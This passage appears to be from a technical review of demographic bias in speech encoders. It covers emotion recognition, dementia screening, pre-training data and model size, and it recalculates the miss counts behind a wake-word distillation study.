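Slaughter and colleagues tested nine self-supervised encoders and seven versions of Whisper. For the emotional recordings, six young actors spoke neutral sentences, producing 60 pleasant and 60 unpleasant clips. Each group of voices had 57 to 60 recordings, and in most comparisons both groups said the same words.

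| Voices compared | Models that placed the first group closer to pleasant speech |
|---|---|
| Younger and older | 15 of 16 |
| American and Korean accents | 15 of 16 |
| Women and men | 14 of 16 |
| European American and African American | 14 of 16 |
| Without and with dysarthria (unclear speech caused by muscle weakness) | 14 of 16 |
| Human and synthetic | 6 of 16 |

In each row, the first group is the one people favoured in psychological tests. Of the 96 results, 63 were significant at the 1% level, and 46 remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

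These scores combine all the layers, but Slaughter and colleagues also repeated the tests on single layers. The share of results that matched human bias was 52% at the first layer, 92% at the middle layer and 73% at the last. If the upper layers had lost all group information, about half the results should match by chance. The association weakens towards the last layer but seems to survive there.

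The agreement between models is less impressive than it looks, because all 16 processed the same recordings. If the older speakers in the sample happened to sound gloomier, every model could pick that up. When Slaughter and colleagues replaced the American and Korean voices with recordings of one actor for each accent, the average effect changed direction. In a British version of the age test, with 12 voices per group, only two models favoured the younger speakers. Small samples make $d$ unreliable: its standard error averaged 0.33 with ten voices per group and 0.12 with 60. (*On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (2024) also considers the effects of model size and compression on bias.)

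### From association to predicted emotion

Slaughter and colleagues tested whether the associations carry over to a downstream task by training small networks on each encoder to predict how pleasant a recording sounds. They ran these networks on the voices from the association tests. In 66 of the 96 comparisons (69%), the group that the encoder placed closer to pleasant speech was also predicted to sound more pleasant.

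This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The networks learned from all 1,800 recordings in the collection that also supplied the pleasant and unpleasant examples, so both measurements depend on how the same six actors express emotion. The association scores and predictions could also agree without any link between a particular encoder's bias and its predictions. Of the 96 association scores, 79 favoured the group that people favour, so if three-quarters of the predictions also favoured that group, the two would agree about 66% of the time by chance.

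In *Emo-bias*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the link on a larger scale, with 15 self-supervised encoders and six collections of emotional speech. They compared women's and men's scores for each emotion using F1, which is high when a recogniser finds most examples of an emotion and raises few false alarms. By the SpEAT measure, all 15 encoders placed women's speech closer to pleasant speech than men's. But across encoders, the strength of this association had little relation to the gap between women's and men's F1 scores for positive and negative emotions. The correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.56, depending on the collection and the emotional recordings used in the test.

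Lin, Wu and colleagues think this contradicts the earlier result, and suggest that their larger training sets and finer-grained comparison explain the difference. The two studies also measured different outcomes. If a recogniser rated every woman as slightly more cheerful than she is, Slaughter and colleagues' test would detect a bias, but the recogniser might still label most recordings correctly for both sexes. *Emo-bias* still shows that SpEAT scores are a poor way to choose an encoder that will be equally accurate for both sexes.

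### Training recordings and labels

The gap between the sexes depended more on the speech collection than on the encoder. On BIIC-Podcast, a collection of Mandarin podcasts, the gap per emotion averaged 8.4 to 11.3 points across the self-supervised encoders, and was still 7.6 points with plain spectral features, which involve no pre-training. Recognisers trained on this collection scored about 25 points higher for men on neutral speech and about 29 points higher for women on happy speech. On MSP-Podcast, an English collection with the same emotion categories, both differences were a few points.

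Lin, Wu and colleagues attribute much of this to the training data. Emotions that listeners heard more often in women tended to have higher F1 scores for women. In the four collections of acted speech, most of the correlations were between 0.5 and 1, although the highest values came from a collection with only four emotions. In the two podcast collections, they were between 0.22 and 0.62.

However, F1 depends on how common an emotion is in the test recordings, so part of this correlation could appear even if the recogniser had the same error rates for women and men. Suppose that, for both sexes, it finds 80% of happy recordings and wrongly labels 10% of the others as happy. If 40% of the women's recordings are happy and 10% of the men's, F1 is 0.82 for women and 0.59 for men. The men's score is lower because false alarms make up a larger share of the recordings labelled happy.

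A later experiment avoids this problem. Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *EMO-Debias*, kept the encoder and the test recordings the same and changed only the training recordings. For each emotion, they made one sex outnumber the other by up to 40 to 1. On MSP-Podcast, for example, men supplied most of the angry and happy recordings and women most of the sad and fearful ones. They then measured the gap between the sexes in the share of genuine examples the recogniser found:

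| Ratio of the sexes within each emotion | Gap, MSP-Podcast | Gap, CREMA-D (acted) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1:5 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 1:20 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 1:40 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

These results are for a frozen WavLM. On MSP-Podcast, overall F1 stayed between 0.41 and 0.43, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the growing gap between the sexes. The growth in the gap must come from the training data, because nothing else changed. The gap of 0.08 to 0.10 that remained when the training data had equal numbers of each sex must have another source, such as the encoder, the labels or a real difference in how clearly the two sexes express emotion.

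The encoder still contributes, since a classifier can learn that angry speakers are usually men only if the representation contains some information about the speaker's sex. Lin, Chou and colleagues tried to remove this information with adversarial training at a ratio of 1:20, but the gap on MSP-Podcast rose from 0.19 to 0.52. They suggest that removing it disrupted the relationships between emotions that often occur together.

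On CREMA-D, adversarial training gave an overall F1 of 0.64 and a difference of 0.66 between the sexes. To produce a difference that large, the recogniser would have had to be nearly perfect for one sex and very poor for the other on many emotions, so the result needs replication.

Giving more weight to the under-represented sex worked much better and left the speaker's sex in the representation. It reduced the gap to 0.08 on MSP-Podcast, though overall F1 fell from 0.43 to 0.37. On CREMA-D, it reduced the gap from 0.28 to 0.17 without lowering F1. But it requires knowing each training speaker's sex. With WavLM on MSP-Podcast, the best methods that didn't use sex labels only reduced the gap from 0.19 to 0.18.

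None of these experiments tests the labels, which come from listeners' opinions. In their survey, Lin, Tsai and colleagues list this subjectivity as a source of bias. *Emo-bias* can't show whether women on Mandarin podcasts really sounded happier or whether listeners expected them to.

High accuracy doesn't show that the labels are sound either. *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition* reports that listeners who have just given an extreme rating tend to rate the next recording closer to that extreme. Models trained on the most affected recordings performed best. This bias concerns the order of the recordings, not the speaker's group, but a recogniser could similarly learn a stereotype that listeners share and score well for reproducing it.

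Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, reported indications of gender bias in HuBERT and WavLM models fine-tuned on CREMA-D. Their method estimates how much each demographic attribute contributes to a model's errors. This helps identify the affected group, but it doesn't show whether the problem lies in the encoder or the labelling.

### Screening for cognitive impairment

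In medical screening, the label can come from a clinical test instead of a listener's impression. In *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection*, Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues (2026) used recordings from the DementiaBank Pitt Corpus of 229 people describing a picture. Of these, 139 had Alzheimer's disease and cognitive impairment, and 90 had no impairment. The two groups were separated by a score of 24 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and reasoning.

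One study trained classifiers to detect impairment from each layer of a 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 model that its developers had already fine-tuned for transcription. Layers 9 and 10 worked best. At layer 9, the average of sensitivity (the share of impaired people detected) and specificity (the share of unimpaired people correctly identified) was 80.6%, compared with 63.4% for standard spectral features.

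Some of that accuracy may come from recognising age. In the full sample, 104 of the 139 impaired people were over 65, compared with 36 of the 90 others. A program that labelled everyone over 65 as impaired would have a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 60%. The average of the two, 67%, is higher than the spectral features achieved, even though the program would use no sign of illness. The wav2vec 2.0 classifier did more than detect age, since it also separated impaired from unimpaired people within each age group.

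Gulzar and colleagues then balanced the data, first by diagnosis (180 people) and then by diagnosis and sex (156 people). The table gives sensitivity and then specificity for one type of classifier at layer 9. The last column gives the AUC in the fully balanced data. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen impaired person scores higher than a randomly chosen unimpaired person from the same group.

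| Group | Original data | Balanced by diagnosis | Balanced by diagnosis and sex | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 76%, 86% | 69%, 85% | 74%, 86% | 0.824 |
| Women | 83%, 68% | 80%, 72% | 74%, 73% | 0.769 |
| 65 and under | 76%, 80% | 78%, 84% | 74%, 79% | 0.746 |
| Over 65 | 83%, 71% | 75%, 69% | 74%, 80% | 0.831 |
| Not depressed | 81%, 73% | 77%, 74% | 77%, 76% | 0.768 |
| Depressed | 81%, 95% | 74%, 100% | 70%, 100% | 0.950 |

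In the original data, the classifier wrongly flagged about a third of unimpaired women and a seventh of unimpaired men. Women made up 70% of the impaired people and 57% of the others, so a woman's voice was some evidence of impairment. Balancing the data by diagnosis and sex made sensitivity equal for women and men, but specificity was still 13 points higher for men.

Gulzar and colleagues conclude that the encoder represents impairment less clearly in women. They argue that the lower AUC for women rules out a badly placed decision threshold as the cause, which is correct in principle, since AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. But the women's impairment was milder. In the balanced data, 5 of the 39 impaired women were severe cases, compared with 14 of the 39 impaired men. Milder cases should be harder to separate from healthy speech with any encoder.

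The remaining gap in specificity, measured on 39 unimpaired women and 39 unimpaired men, could also be chance. Even if the researchers had tested each person once, a 95% interval for the 13-point difference would run from about −5 to 31 points. They report the difference as significant because they compared results over five random splits, but the splits reuse the same people. With a different classifier at layer 10, specificity was 3 points higher for women than for men in the original data and 12 points lower after full balancing.

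The results for depression are even less certain, since only ten unimpaired people were depressed. Detecting depression itself among the impaired people barely worked (the best average of sensitivity and specificity was 61.3%, at layer 2), so Gulzar and colleagues didn't compare groups on that task.

### Designs that separate the causes

Each possible cause calls for changing one part of the system and keeping the others fixed:

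| Possible cause | Change | Keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Group information in the encoder | The encoder, or the information it carries | Recordings, labels and classifier design |
| Group differences in the labels | The source of the labels | Recordings and encoder |
| Unequal training data | Each group's share of every category | Encoder, labels and test recordings |

*Emo-bias* follows the first row by swapping encoders, and *EMO-Debias* follows the third. The second row is the hardest to carry out because nobody has a perfect record of what a speaker felt. Researchers could have listeners rate the same performance before and after software changes the apparent sex of the voice. Any difference in the ratings would come from the listeners or from flaws in the conversion.

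Shamsaie and Modarressi chose the style of each recording in the synthetic speech described earlier, so the labels don't depend on listeners' opinions. The data were also perfectly balanced, which leaves the encoder and the synthesiser as explanations for the gaps between the sexes in style recognition. Their adapter roughly halved the gaps they measured.

Clinical researchers can't assign dementia to a voice in this way, so they have to match people. A stronger version of the Pitt study would compare men and women of the same age and with the same severity of impairment, and repeat the comparison with several encoders. If the gap remained with every encoder, the cause would more likely be the diagnosis, the sample or the illness than the encoder. The Pitt recordings alone are too few for this, since they include only 14 men and 22 women with severe impairment, before any matching by age.

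## Pre-training data, model size and group differences

The same approach applies to pre-training data: change the audio and keep the rest of the encoder fixed.

Most of the evidence for large and varied pre-training data consists of averages. Mohamed and colleagues describe a recogniser that worked better when its encoder had learned from 8,000 hours of diverse speech instead of 960 hours of audiobooks. They also describe experiments with six domains, comparing a recogniser trained on labelled recordings from the target domain with one trained on labelled recordings from elsewhere. Pre-training on unlabelled audio closed 66% to 73% of the gap between them. If the two had WERs of 10% and 20%, for example, pre-training would lower the second to about 13%.

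Mohamed and colleagues attribute this gain to audio from outside the target domain, but the original study, *Robust wav2vec 2.0* (2021), appears to attribute it to unlabelled audio from the target domain. If so, most of the gain came from including recordings from the target domain in pre-training, rather than many other kinds of recording. By analogy, a group of speakers would benefit most from being well represented in the pre-training audio.

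### Recording conditions and speaker groups

An encoder that handles varied recording conditions well does not necessarily handle all speaker groups well. A poor telephone line distorts most voices in similar ways, so an encoder can learn to compensate from almost anyone's calls. But an accent changes the vowels and consonants, and the encoder can learn those changes only from speakers with that accent or a similar one.

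The two kinds of robustness overlap. Lin, Tsai and colleagues note that telephone codecs, which compress speech for transmission, degrade women's speech more than men's, so extra telephone audio might help women most. They also note that speech collections over-represent prestigious varieties of a language. Adding more recordings from the same sources could leave the other varieties as rare as before.

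### Sex, content and speaking rate

The first experiments to deliberately vary the speakers in the pre-training data used encoders that are tiny by current standards. In *Don't speak too fast*, Meng, Chou and colleagues (2021) pre-trained APC and TERA, which learns to reconstruct altered parts of the spectrogram. Each encoder had three layers and learned from 100 hours of audiobooks. They varied the share of women's speech from 0% to 100%, then trained linear classifiers for five tasks on the last layer.

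Encoders pre-trained on speech from only one sex usually performed worst. Replacing 10% to 20% of that audio with speech from the other sex was enough to match the performance of balanced data, and sometimes to beat it. When Meng and colleagues tested men and women separately, the effects were clearest in speaker identification and, with APC, in recognising speech sounds. Accuracy for women dropped rapidly as the share of men's speech rose, and vice versa, but including 10% to 20% of speech from the underrepresented sex could again close the gap. Emotion recognition accuracy hardly changed. They couldn't compare men and women on keyword spotting, the task closest to wake-word detection, because its recordings don't have sex labels.

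French wav2vec 2.0 models were also fairly robust to sex imbalance in their pre-training data. Pre-training on speech from only one sex lowered overall performance when the encoder was fine-tuned for transcription, but with a frozen encoder, balanced pre-training didn't always give the best results. The relative difference in performance between women and men was similar after balanced and single-sex pre-training.

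These results suggest that an encoder needs some speech from each sex but not equal amounts. They may not apply to accents, because sex makes little difference to transcription in most of the studies described earlier. A large speech corpus is also unlikely to contain almost no women by accident, but it could easily contain almost no Vietnamese speakers of English.

Meng and colleagues also varied the word choice and speaking rate of the pre-training speech. Whether sentences used rare or common words made little difference, but speaking rate mattered more. TERA reached 86.4% on keyword spotting after pre-training on the slowest speech and 81.4% after the fastest, while APC reached 89.1% and 87.6%. Doubling the playback speed of the pre-training audio lowered performance on every task, but it also shortened 100 hours of audio to 50, which may explain part of the loss. Speaking rate changes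 with age and fluency, so it could plausibly affect some groups more than others, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Hours, speakers and accents

A collection described as "diverse" can have many hours, languages, accents or speakers, but not necessarily all of these. In *Measuring the Impact of Domain Factors in Self-Supervised Pre-Training*, Sanabria, Hsu and colleagues (2022) used synthetic speech to isolate the effect of the number of speakers. They generated the same sentences with between 1 and 100 voices, pre-trained wav2vec 2.0 on the result, and fine-tuned it on 10 hours of real audiobooks. On the harder of two test sets, WER fell from 54.1% with one voice to 40.9% with 50, but using 100 voices lowered it only to 39.3%.

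They also scrambled the pre-training speech. Shuffling the words raised WER from 35.5% to 36.5%, while shuffling the individual sounds raised it to 46.6%. Sound patterns seem to matter much more in pre-training than grammar does. This is a reason to expect accents to matter too, although no accent changes speech as drastically as shuffling its sounds.

Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues (2022) used real audiobooks in *More Speaking or More Speakers?* and varied the hours of speech and the number of speakers separately. The table shows the word error rate (WER) of wav2vec 2.0 Large on the harder development set, after fine-tuning on 10 hours of labelled speech from 251 people.

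| Pre-training audio | About 520 speakers | About 1,040 speakers | 2,087 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 108 hours | 46.0% | 45.9% | 46.5% |
| About 216 hours | 30.4% | 29.8% | 30.7% |
| About 430 hours | | 21.7% | 21.9% |

Doubling the number of speakers had almost no effect compared with the large gain from doubling the hours of audio. This fits the levelling-off in the synthetic experiment, because even the smallest number of speakers here is far above 50. But the extra speakers were volunteers from the same audiobook collection, and Berrebbi and colleagues left the choice of accents to future research.

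Drawing more speakers at random from the same population increases the number from each group but not the group's share. If 2% of the population has a particular accent, 50 speakers will include about one person with it, and 5,000 will include about 100. The best argument for very large pre-training collections is that even a tiny share of them can be a lot of speech. If a group supplied 0.1% of 4.5 million hours, that would be 4,500 hours, more than four times the size of the 960-hour audiobook collection. The argument against is that training minimises the average loss, and the group would still make up only 0.1% of that average. These figures alone are not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

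The clearest experiment on accents varied the labelled speech used for fine-tuning, not the pre-training audio. In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned MMS, a family of wav2vec 2.0 models that Meta pre-trained on more than 1,400 languages. They tested accents absent from the labelled speech and measured character error rate, which is like WER but counts characters instead of words.

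With five hours of American English, raising the number of speakers from 5 to 15 lowered the error rate on six non-native accents from 17.3% to 15.7%. With two and a half hours of Mandarin, the same change lowered the error rate on unseen regional accents from 60.3% to 39.9%. Adding accents while keeping the number of speakers fixed brought minimal benefit. However, the English comparison replaced at most four of 20 American speakers, with one speaker each from places such as Ireland and New Zealand, and there is no obvious reason why an Irish accent should help a recogniser with a Korean one.

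Yong and colleagues also fine-tuned on a single American speaker, for up to 40 hours. As the hours increased, the error rate kept falling on American speech but stayed at around 20% on non-native speech. The gap therefore widened, even though the model had been pre-trained on more than 1,400 languages.

### Comparing encoders with different pre-training audio

In their layer-by-layer study, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues found the same pattern of differences between native and non-native English speakers in an encoder pre-trained only on French (7,000 hours) as in the English-only and multilingual encoders. The French encoder shouldn't have this gap if an excess of native English in the pre-training audio caused it. They conclude that something about certain groups in the test data probably makes their speech hard to represent, whatever the pre-training audio.

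Another possible explanation is that the researchers trained every decoder on the same English commands, so any bias from those recordings would appear with all the encoders. The French encoder was also the only one of the seven without a significant link between lower WER and a wider dialect gap on Sonos.

The choice of encoder affects the size of the gap between groups. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, the WER gap between Spanish and English speakers was 8.7 points with HuBERT and 11.0 with wav2vec 2.0 on the same recordings. A gap between two age groups was clear with both encoders but almost vanished with Whisper.

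The table uses figures from Herron, Rossato and colleagues for a closer comparison of how well linear classifiers identified speech sounds from encoders fine-tuned for speech recognition. Scores are macro-F1, where 1 is perfect, and each gap is the difference between the best and worst groups. The last column, calculated here from the published figures, is the dialect gap divided by 1 minus the score.

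| Encoder | Pre-training audio | Score | Age gap | Dialect gap | Ethnicity gap | Dialect gap relative to shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 960 hours, English | 0.87 | 4.18% | 7.70% | 3.46% | 59% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, multilingual | 56,000 hours, 53 languages | 0.90 | 3.02% | 6.23% | 2.34% | 62% |
| WavLM Base+ | 94,000 hours, English | 0.88 | 3.85% | 5.26% | 2.39% | 44% |
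| WavLM Large | 94,000 hours, English | 0.91 | 2.74% | 4.48% | 2.43% | 50% |

The first two rows are the best evidence here that more varied pre-training narrows gaps, because the models have about the same size and the same basic training task. The multilingual encoder has smaller gaps for age, dialect and ethnicity. But it also makes fewer errors overall, and relative to those errors its dialect gap is no smaller. (The scores are rounded to two decimal places, so 59% and 62% are indistinguishable.)

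Even the smaller absolute gap can't be attributed to the number of languages. The multilingual encoder was trained on nearly 60 times as much audio, from different sources, and English is one of its 53 languages, so its training data may include more English speakers. WavLM Large was trained only on English and has an even smaller dialect gap. WavLM also has a different training task, which includes picking out one voice from two, so its advantage could come from the task, the extra audio or both.

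Herron, Hjuler and colleagues list the multilingual encoder with 436,000 hours of pre-training audio, but Mohamed and colleagues give 56,000 for this 53-language model. The larger figure almost certainly belongs to XLS-R, a later family of models for which *DONDO* gives 436,000 hours and 128 languages. The layer-by-layer study calls the 53-language model XLS-R, which probably explains the mix-up. Anyone using the larger figure to estimate how gaps between groups change with scale would overstate this model's pre-training audio almost eightfold.

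### Model size and compression

Models pre-trained on very large collections are usually larger too, and size alone could narrow the gaps between groups. The two WavLM models were pre-trained on the same audio but have about 100 million and 300 million parameters. The larger model has smaller gaps for age and dialect and practically the same gap for ethnicity, but its dialect gap is slightly larger relative to the errors it still makes.

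Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, compared more model sizes. They tested Whisper and SeamlessM4T (Meta's translation system, which contains w2v-BERT 2.0) on 26 accent groups in the Edinburgh corpus of conversations. The gap here is the difference in WER between the best and worst groups. Some gaps exceed 100 points because the models insert extra words.

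| System | Average WER, original | Gap, original (points) | Average WER, fine-tuned | Gap, fine-tuned (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 96.0% | 124.0 | 48.9% | 54.1 |
| Whisper Base | 65.5% | 103.6 | 38.7% | 47.9 |
| Whisper Small | 67.8% | 120.5 | 32.9% | 39.4 |
| Whisper Medium | 61.1% | 92.6 | 31.8% | 47.6 |
| Whisper Large | 58.3% | 114.0 | 26.7% | 30.1 |
| SeamlessM4T Medium | 67.2% | 42.5 | 40.5% | 50.8 |
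| SeamlessM4T Large | 65.3% | 52.7 | 29.4% | 43.3 |

After fine-tuning, larger versions of Whisper tend to have smaller WER gaps between groups, except for Medium. But their average WER falls almost as fast. The gap is 1.1 times the average WER for both the smallest and the largest version, and higher for the three in between. Increasing model size seems to reduce errors for most groups without making their error rates more equal in relative terms.

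Individual speakers may account for some of these differences. The corpus has only 40 hours of speech across all 26 groups, and the gap between the best and worst groups depends entirely on those two. Romanian and Italian accents differed by nearly 20 points, although the languages are closely related.

*On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* tests the effect of model size using the association test that compares groups of voices with pleasant and unpleasant speech. It concludes that size has little effect, though it would be more exact to say that the effect has no consistent direction. From the Base to the Large version of wav2vec 2.0, both pre-trained on the same 960 hours, the score for sex fell from 1.21 to 0.58, while the score for American against Korean accents rose from 0.21 to 0.69.

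The shape of the network and the length of training had clearer effects. Encoders with three wide layers mostly had lower scores than encoders with twelve narrow layers and a similar number of parameters. Scores also tended to be higher late in pre-training than early on, so longer training didn't weaken the associations.

The researchers then compressed the encoders by pruning, which removes parts of a trained network and retrains the rest, and by distillation into a smaller encoder. Pruning rows from the feed-forward part of each layer lowered all three scores in wav2vec 2.0, but raised the error rate for speech sounds from 5.7% to 8.9% at moderate pruning and 17.3% at the heaviest. Distillation generally raised the score for sex and lowered the one for age. The emotion studies found that these scores are a poor guide to differences in accuracy, so neither set of results shows whether a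 compressed encoder would make more errors for one group.

### Encoders trained on a million hours or more

The wake-word hypothesis concerns far larger datasets than those used to train WavLM or wav2vec 2.0. The first version of w2v-BERT 2.0 was trained on open speech audio, according to *SeamlessM4T*. The later version was trained on 4.5 million hours, a figure that *SENSE models* (2025) also gives. This is about ten times as much audio as XLS-R used, but it covers only about 12% more languages, so the increase came mainly from more audio per language.

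Some evidence suggests that training on more languages or tasks helps. *DONDO* describes tests on AfriSpeech-200, a collection of English in 120 African accents, in which many pre-trained models got much worse while multilingual or multitask systems declined less. But those systems differ from the others in more than their languages. Multilingual training also doesn't guarantee equal performance, as *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (2024) reports gaps between the sexes in multilingual recognisers.

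Swain and colleagues' work on SeamlessM4T comes closest to a group-level test of w2v-BERT 2.0 in transcription. Before fine-tuning, SeamlessM4T's gaps between groups were less than half the size of Whisper's, which they attribute to stronger multilingual pre-training. But its average WER was higher than Whisper Large's, and a few groups with many inserted words could have inflated Whisper's gaps. After ordinary fine-tuning, SeamlessM4T Large had the larger gap, at 43.3 points compared with 30.1 for Whisper Large. In SeamlessM4T Medium, fine-tuning lowered the average WER by 27 points but widened the gap by 8 points.

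The fine-tuning method had a large effect on the gap. With the same pre-training, the gap in SeamlessM4T Large fell from 43.3 to 28.5 points, the smallest gap in the study, when Swain and colleagues added a penalty on overconfident outputs. These figures also reflect the system's decoder and its earlier training on transcribed speech, so they don't measure how evenly the encoder alone represents each group.

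Commercial systems give a rough indication of whether scale removes differences between accents. Shamsaie and Modarressi tested OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live on spoken questions. The first answered 93.8% correctly in a General American accent and 88.1% in a Mandarin accent, and the second 94.6% and 89.8%. Both systems made nearly twice as many errors for the Mandarin accent, even though their developers presumably had access to enormous amounts of speech.

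Existing models may allow a more direct test of pre-training scale. The two versions of w2v-BERT 2.0 are the same size but were pre-trained on different amounts of audio. Training the same decoder on each frozen encoder, with the Sonos recordings, would show whether the additional audio narrowed the gaps for age and dialect. No published study appears to have done this. The comparison would not show which of the added speakers, accents or recording conditions was responsible for any improvement, unless Meta also released a description of who is in the audio.

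## A large encoder as teacher for a wake-word detector

An encoder with 600 million parameters is too large to run all day on a phone, so the detector has to benefit from it indirectly. The last step in the wake-word argument is that a small student model can learn a large teacher's evenness across groups. López and colleagues tested this on OK Aura, a private collection of about 5,800 recordings (4.5 hours) from 546 people. All the speech is in Spanish. Some recordings contain the wake phrase, alone or inside a sentence. Others contain noise or near misses, such as "Hola Laura" or a sentence with the word "hockey", which sounds rather like "OK".

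The test set has 575 recordings from 47 people, 20 women and 27 men. According to the group sizes in the results, 500 of the recordings contain the wake phrase. The evaluation compares groups by sex, age and accent, excluding those with fewer than 20 test recordings. Three age bands between 21 and 50 remain, along with four accents: central-southern Spain (26 speakers), southern Spain (7), northern Spain (7) and non-native (4). Nobody in the test set is under 21, so the evaluation can't show how well the detector works for children, who had the most errors in the Sonos recordings.

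The teacher consists of a frozen w2v-BERT 2.0, a learned weighted sum of its 24 layers, an attention module and a linear classifier. The student's input is a 1.5-second window of audio, reduced to 29 frames of 13 numbers each. A single recurrent layer processes the frames in order, keeping a running memory of them, and is followed by a classifier. The student has 145,600 parameters, about 1/4,000 as many as the encoder.

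### What passes from teacher to student

The student minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(p_S, y) + (1-\delta)\,\tau^2\,D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p_T^{\tau}\,\|\,p_S^{\tau}\right)$$

The first term is the usual penalty for predictions that differ from the true label $y$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student's probabilities $p_S$ equal the teacher's probabilities $p_T$. López and colleagues set δ to 0.2, so most of the weight is on matching the teacher.

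The temperature τ, set to 2, softens both sets of probabilities before the comparison. With two classes, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds. If the teacher is 98% sure that it heard the wake phrase, the odds are 49 to 1, which soften to 7 to 1, or 87.5%. If it is 99.9% sure, the softened figure is 96.9%. Softening therefore makes it easier for the student to learn which clips the teacher found slightly harder. (The factor τ² makes up for the smaller gradients that softening produces.)

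The two probabilities add up to 1, so the teacher supplies just one number per clip. Two teachers that gave the same number for every training clip would produce the same student, even if one relied on layer 2 of its encoder and the other on layer 24. The experiment therefore doesn't test the premise about upper layers. A test could compare errors by group between a teacher built on the bottom eight layers and one built on the top eight.

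The experiment also doesn't fully isolate the teacher's effect. The student starts from the weights of the finished baseline detector and trains further with a different optimiser, which might change a few decisions even without a teacher. The experiment lacks a control with the same extra training but with δ set to 1, which removes the teacher.

### The published reductions

López and colleagues scored each group with F1, which combines missed wake phrases and false accepts, and defined the gap as the largest difference in F1 between any two groups. For comparison, they trained the small detector without a teacher on altered audio. Frequency masking blanks out a random band of frequencies, and filter augmentation makes some bands louder or quieter. FreqMixStyle blends the frequency statistics of two recordings, and device responses imitate different microphones. The table shows how much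 each method reduced the baseline's gaps. A negative figure means the gap grew.

| Method | Sex | Age | Accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 79.64% | 85.35% | 41.05% |
| Distilled student | 67.35% | 15.10% | −20.13% |
| Frequency masking | 39.94% | 83.65% | 40.48% |
| Filter augmentation | 88.26% | 30.14% | −40.19% |
| FreqMixStyle | −21.42% | 34.12% | 40.48% |
| Device responses | 67.35% | 0.00% | −20.13% |
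| Distillation and frequency masking | 21.24% | 15.10% | −40.19% |

López and colleagues conclude that distillation narrowed the gaps for sex and age but did not consistently narrow the gap for accent. They suggest that the labelled recordings contain too few accents for the teacher to provide accent-neutral targets. They recommend frequency masking, the only method that narrowed all three gaps for the small detector.

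These percentages look large because the original gaps were tiny. The baseline's F1 was 0.9863 for men and 0.9825 for women, a gap of 0.0038. The gap was 0.0129 for age and 0.0092 for accent.

### Rebuilding the counts

The paper doesn't say how many wake phrases each detector missed, but one can work it out from the scores. The counts below are a reconstruction, which assumes that there were no false accepts. If a group said the phrase $n$ times and the detector missed $m$ of them, then

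$$F_1 = \frac{2(n-m)}{2n-m}$$

Seven misses among the 204 phrases spoken by women give a score of 394/401 = 0.9825, and eight misses among the 296 spoken by men give 576/584 = 0.9863. Both match the published scores. No other combination of misses and false accepts gives the published baseline score for women or for any of the three age bands.

The reported reductions then reveal the counts for the other detectors. If the student missed six of the women's phrases instead of seven, the women's F1 rises to 396/402 = 0.98507. With the men unchanged at 0.98630, the gap falls from 0.003758 to 0.001227, a reduction of 67.35%, exactly as published. The same method gives these counts of missed phrases:

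| Group | Wake phrases | Baseline | Teacher | Student | Frequency masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 204 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Men | 296 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Aged 21–30 | 115 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Aged 41–50 | 265 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Central-southern accent | 278 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Northern accent | 70 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

One additional detection, possibly of a single recording of a woman in her forties from central-southern Spain, accounts for all three of the student's results. It shrank the sex gap by two-thirds because women had scored lower than men, and it widened the accent gap by a fifth because central-southern speakers had already scored higher than northern speakers. The student missed no more northern phrases than the baseline did, so accent diversity isn't needed to explain the wider accent gap.

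The teacher missed 13 fewer phrases than the baseline, and the student missed one fewer. By this reconstruction, very little of the teacher's advantage reached the student for any group. Imitating different microphones, which doesn't involve a teacher, gave the same figures for sex and accent as distillation.

It is also unclear whether the baseline had a sex gap to close. It missed 3.4% of the women's phrases and 2.7% of the men's. If every recording were independent, a 95% interval for the difference would run from about −2.4 to 3.8 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because each person supplied about ten of the wake phrases.

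The teacher's improvement is much harder to attribute to chance, because it missed only two of 500 phrases. But its gaps between groups are small mainly because it made so few mistakes. It missed 0.49% of the women's phrases and 0.34% of the men's, so its miss rate was 1.45 times as high for women, compared with 1.27 times for the baseline. Two misses are far too few to estimate a ratio, and too few to show that the encoder treats groups evenly in any sense beyond being accurate for nearly everybody.

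### Gaps that close from the top

Frequency masking narrowed the gaps partly because the detector missed more phrases from the groups it had served better. Misses rose from eight to ten for men and fell from seven to six for women, leaving men with the lower score. They rose from seven to nine for central-southern speakers and stayed at three for northern speakers. In total the detector missed 16 phrases, one more than the baseline. López and colleagues suggest that masking makes the detector draw on more of the spectrum instead of relying on bands that correlate with demographics. That may be so, but the changes in these counts could also have other explanations.

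Misses for the youngest speakers rose from one to three, which is consistent with the published 83.65% reduction. Three misses give an F1 of 0.9868, but the paper reports 0.9880 for this group. No number of misses can produce that score, so it may be an error.

The paper's reported reductions are also inconsistent with its definition of the gap. It defines the gap as the largest difference between any two groups, but the reductions match the change between the two groups that were furthest apart at baseline. With masking, the accent gap in the paper's F1 scores falls only from 0.0092 to 0.0089, or about 3%, because non-native speakers replace central-southern speakers as the best-served group. The reported 40.48% is the change between central-southern and northern speakers alone.

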